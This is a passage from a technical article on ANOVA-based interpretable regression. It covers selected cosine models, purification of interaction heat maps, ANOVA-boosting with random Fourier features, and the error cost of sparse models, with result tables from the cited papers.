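| Friedman 2 (thousands) | 15.6 | 36.15 | 21.50 | 19.61 | 18.13 | 17.21 |
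| Friedman 3 (thousandths) | 10 | 45.42 | 22.21 | 18.12 | 23.15 | 20.69 |

(The paper gives the noise variances of the last two as 125 and 0.1, but these must be standard deviations, since several errors for Friedman 3 are far below 0.1.)

The comparison gives the cosines an advantage. The other results come from a 2003 study, and Potts and Schmischke seem to have chosen the terms on one dataset and reused them for the 100 datasets behind each figure in the last column. The other methods had to learn the structure from 200 rows each time.

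The gains were smaller on real data. The table compares their median error with the best result in an earlier paper on the same data. The airfoil error is relative to the size of the outcome, and the others are root mean squared errors. The outcomes in the last two datasets range from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Inputs | Terms kept | Earlier method | Its error | Selected cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
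| Cooling load of buildings | 8 | 22 of 36 | Gradient boosting | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Heating load of buildings | 8 | 28 of 36 | Random forest | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 14 of 15 | Sparse random features | 0.0277 | 0.0161 |
| California housing | 8 | 21 of 36 | Local neural networks | 0.1145 | 0.1090 |
| Aircraft ailerons | 40 | 43 of 820 | Local neural networks | 0.0460 | 0.0457 |

Only the ailerons model is strongly sparse. To fit it, Potts and Schmischke first fitted main effects alone, dropped 29 of the 40 inputs, and then considered pairwise interactions only among the remaining 11. This saves a lot of work but would drop any input that affects the output only through interactions.

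The indices used to decide which terms to drop are also less reliable for real data. The cosines are uncorrelated only if the inputs are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and rescaling an income column to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it evenly spread or independent of the other inputs. *Interpretable transformed ANOVA approximation on the example of the prevention of forest fires* (Potts and Schmischke, 2021) adapts the method to normally distributed inputs by replacing each value with its percentile under the normal distribution. This corrects the shape of each input's distribution but doesn't remove the dependence between inputs.

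### Why a sparse-looking fit can mislead

A list of the terms in a fitted model can be a poor guide to its components. Suppose we fit the running example using only functions of pairs. One perfect fit is

(x1·x2 + ½x1) + ½x1,

where the first function belongs to the pair x1, x2 and the second to the pair x1, x3. The function for x1 and x3 has a variance of 0.25, an eighth of the total, so x3 looks somewhat important. But it doesn't depend on x3 at all.

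Potts and Weidensager describe this problem for a function of 20 inputs with one interaction, between x1 and x2, and separate effects of x3, x4 and x5. If every term in the model must use two inputs, the main effect of x1 can be spread over the 19 pairs that contain it, most of which include an input the function doesn't use. Counting how often each input appears in the model then gives weight to all 20. The usual penalty on squared coefficients favors this spreading, because writing x1 as 19 equal pieces reduces the sum of squared coefficients from 1 to 1/19.

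The opposite error is also possible. A model may have a single heat map and no curves, and so look like a pure interaction, even though much of the heat map consists of main effects. EBMs and other models with both curves and heat maps can have either problem, because we can add any function of x1 to a heat map and subtract it from the curve for x1 without changing the model's predictions.

### Purification

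Lengerich and co-authors' algorithm from 2020, called purification, fixes this by moving averages out of the interactions:

1. Find the average of each row of a heat map, weighting each cell by how often it occurs. Subtract the average from the row and add it to the curve of that row's input.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each curve into the constant.

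If the model has higher-order interactions, we start with those that involve the most inputs and then move to those that involve fewer. Every step adds to one term exactly what it subtracts from another, so the predictions stay the same.

One example is a model with two binary inputs and one heat map, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the heat map's four cells, first for independent inputs that are each 1 half the time, and then for inputs that are equal 80% of the time.

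| x1, x2 | Fitted heat map | Independent: after rows | After columns | Equal in 80%: after rows | After columns | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.8 | −0.64 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

With independent inputs, one round is enough. The constant is 0.25, and each input has a main effect of 0.25 when it is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. The two main effects and the interaction have equal variances, so main effects account for two-thirds of the variance of what looked like a pure interaction.

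With dependent inputs, correcting the columns changes the row averages, so we have to repeat both corrections. Each round multiplies the remaining averages by 0.36, the square of the correlation between the inputs. The final values are those of the generalized decomposition, which we found earlier for this example by solving equations.

Purifying the pairs-only fit of the running example moves both copies of ½x1 into the main effect of x1. The heat map for x1 and x3 is then zero, as it should be.

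Purification depends on the cell weights, which are uncertain where data are sparse. It also cannot correct errors in the fitted function. If an EBM contains a small curve for an irrelevant input, and its heat maps do not cancel that curve, the model's predictions depend on the input, so purification leaves the curve in place.

### ANOVA-boosting

Potts and Weidensager build a similar correction into the choice of terms. Their method, ANOVA-boosting, is unrelated to boosted trees. It chooses the terms for a model made of random Fourier features, which are waves with random directions and frequencies. The model is a weighted sum of many such waves, and training sets only the weights.

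If each wave uses just a few inputs, we can sort the waves by which inputs they use. ANOVA-boosting finds the sets of inputs that deserve waves. The version for independent inputs works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum order q. Draw an equal number of waves for every set of exactly q inputs, and fit all the weights with a mild penalty on their squares.
2. For each set, add up its waves to get a function of those inputs. Subtract the averages over each smaller group of inputs with the Möbius formula, using averages over the rows, so that only the interaction of order q is left. Estimate its variance.
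3. Drop every set whose interaction has less than a chosen share of the output variance, such as 1%.
4. Add all sets of the next lower order that are not inside a set we have kept. Draw waves for them and refit.
5. Repeat down to single inputs.

In the running example with q = 2, the first fit may put half of x1 into the function for the pair x1, x3. Nothing is left of that function after we subtract averages, so we drop the pair, and we also drop the pair x2, x3. We keep the pair x1, x2 because its interaction has half the variance. The only input outside that pair is x3, and its curve is close to zero in the next fit, so we drop it too.

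The final list never contains both a set and one of its subsets, because waves for x1 and x2 together can also reproduce the main effect of either input. This keeps the list short, but we have to decompose the final model to find out which main effects it contains.

The procedure also keeps the later fits small. In one of Potts and Weidensager's examples, the function has seven inputs, so the first fit includes 35 triples, and the procedure keeps one. The second fit includes that triple and the 18 pairs not contained in it, and the procedure keeps one of those pairs. The third fit includes the triple, the pair and the two single inputs that are in neither.

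With dependent inputs, subtracting averages in this way no longer gives the components. The second version therefore starts with every set up to order q and adds a penalty for breaking hierarchical orthogonality. It minimizes

Σ (y − Σ g_S(x_S))² + λ · Σ (average of g_S · w)².

The first sum runs over the rows, y is the outcome, and g_S is the sum of the waves for S. The last sum runs over every set S and every wave w, including the constant, that belongs to a strict subset of S. The penalty is zero when each component g_S is uncorrelated with all the waves of the strict subsets of S. TreeHFD's loss has the same purpose but uses cell averages instead of waves.

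The algorithm then drops the sets of order q whose structural contribution is small, refits, and continues with the next lower order. The structural contribution is the right criterion because a component's combined share can be zero even when the model uses it. Dropping sets of all orders in one pass would be faster, but Potts and Weidensager found that this did not detect the correct terms, because the first fit estimates the low-order terms too poorly.

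### How much ANOVA-boosting helps

ANOVA-boosting only selects sets of inputs, so Potts and Weidensager combined it with two existing methods for training random Fourier features, SHRIMP and HARFE. SHRIMP starts with more waves than rows and repeatedly deletes those with the smallest weights. HARFE keeps a fixed number of waves but changes which ones it keeps as it trains. The table gives mean squared errors on new points, averaged over ten runs, for independent inputs and normally distributed frequencies. The polynomial is x4² + x2·x3 + x1·x2 + x4.

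| Function | Inputs | Rows | SHRIMP | SHRIMP, boosted | HARFE | HARFE, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 300 | 0.0000018 | 0.0000014 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Polynomial | 10 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0000015 | 2.38 | 0.22 |
| Ishigami | 5 | 500 | 0.0082 | 0.000027 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Ishigami | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0055 | 0.000026 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Friedman 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 5.32 | 0.48 |
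| Friedman 1 | 10 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.0098 | 5.82 | 2.05 |

Boosting helped SHRIMP most when there were several unused inputs to remove. On the Friedman 1 function, which uses five inputs, it reduced the error by a factor of 39 when the data had ten inputs, but by only 16% when the data had just those five.

Across two sets of runs with different frequency distributions, boosting raised the error in 5 of 24 comparisons. In the worst case, HARFE on the five-input Ishigami function, the error more than quadrupled, although Potts and Weidensager describe the boosted errors as smaller or at least comparable.

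The second version did better. It lowered SHRIMP's error in all 18 settings, by factors between 1.8 and about 5,500. For the Ishigami function with ten inputs, for example, the error fell from between 0.31 and 0.48 to between 0.0008 and 0.006, depending on the type of dependence. (One of the 18 settings actually has independent inputs, since the Gumbel copula it uses is equivalent to independence when its parameter is 1.)

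In another test, with nine normally distributed inputs and 500 rows, the second version picked out the correct terms of a modified Friedman function under three patterns of correlation, including one with correlations as strong as −0.8. It also found that x1 and x2 gain main effects when they are correlated, as they should. (The exact indices in the paper belong to 30·sin(0.1πx1x2) + 5·(x3 − ½)² + 10x4 + 5x5, not to the printed formula, which has 10 and 20 in place of 30 and 5.)

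All these tests used formulas with few terms, and errors near 0.000001 are possible only because the outputs contained almost no noise. Potts and Weidensager leave the effect of noise to future work. They also found that stronger dependence required a larger penalty λ, so λ needs tuning.

### What a sparse model loses

Leaving out a real interaction adds a definite amount to a model's error. For independent inputs, Bartel and Schröter (2026), in *Learning and Leveraging Anisotropy Parameters in ANOVA Approximation*, write the squared error as the errors in the terms we keep plus the full variances of the terms we leave out. If the inputs also have mean zero, the best model of x1·x2·x3 limited to pairwise interactions predicts zero everywhere.

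Selection methods may miss an interaction without giving any sign of it. Potts and Schmischke suggest, among other things, fitting low-order terms first, then adding larger interactions among the inputs that turn out to be important. For x1·x2·x3, no input looks important in the first fit, so the right triple is never added. ANOVA-boosting can find it if we start with q = 3, but with 20 inputs the first fit must then include 1,140 triples.

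Including a term also adds error. In a least-squares fit with n rows, p coefficients and noise of variance σ², noise adds roughly σ²·p/n to the mean squared error, so a term with p coefficients is worth including only if its variance is larger than about σ²·p/n. With 200 rows, noise of variance 1 and three cosines per input, a three-way interaction has 27 coefficients, so its variance would have to exceed about 0.135.

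The same arithmetic suggests that three-way interactions would not have helped with the housing data. The 56 possible triples would need 1,512 coefficients, and Potts and Schmischke trained on about 10,000 rows. If noise is a fifth of the variance in house prices, including all the triples would add an error of about 3% of the variance in house prices. In Bénard's decomposition of an xgboost model for these data, interactions among three or more inputs accounted for only 1% of the output variance. Potts and Schmischke saw no gain from going beyond pairs on any of their five real datasets.

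Their housing model was still less accurate than boosted trees. Its error is about $53,000, so it explains about 79% of the variance in prices, while Bénard reports 83% for xgboost. The comparison is rough because the training sets differ. But since main effects and pairs reproduce nearly all of the xgboost model, most of the gap probably comes from fewer training rows and from fitting smooth cosines to a function with sharp changes, not from the limit on interaction order.

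Lou and co-authors similarly found in 2013 that GA2Ms were almost as accurate as the best unrestricted models on a number of real datasets. Dropping the pairwise terms as well can increase error much more. In Koike's comparison on bicycle rentals, it roughly doubled the typical error of an EBM.

Recent work also tries to distribute a fixed number of coefficients better. A smooth component needs few waves and a rough one needs many, but we don't know beforehand which components are smooth. Bartel and Schröter start with the same number of waves for each input of a component, measure how quickly the coefficients shrink as the frequency rises, and move waves from the smooth directions to the rough ones. For a function of two inputs that is much smoother in one than in the other, this can make the squared error fall like m^(−3/2) instead of m^(−1), where m is the number of waves.

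With 100,000 noise-free rows, one round of the adjustment reduced the error about tenfold for a function of two inputs. For a function of five inputs, each of the first two rounds reduced the error about tenfold. For a function of ten inputs, the error fell threefold overall.

With noise, the adjustment did not improve the fit to the five-input function. Bartel and Schröter had kept all 25 terms up to order three, and measuring the smoothness took at least 5 waves for each one-input term, 25 for each two-input term and 125 for each three-input term. The total, at least 1,525, was enough for the model to start fitting noise however the waves were arranged. Bartel and Schröter suggest removing the small terms first. They tested only known formulas, so it is still unknown how much the adjustment would help with data like the house prices.
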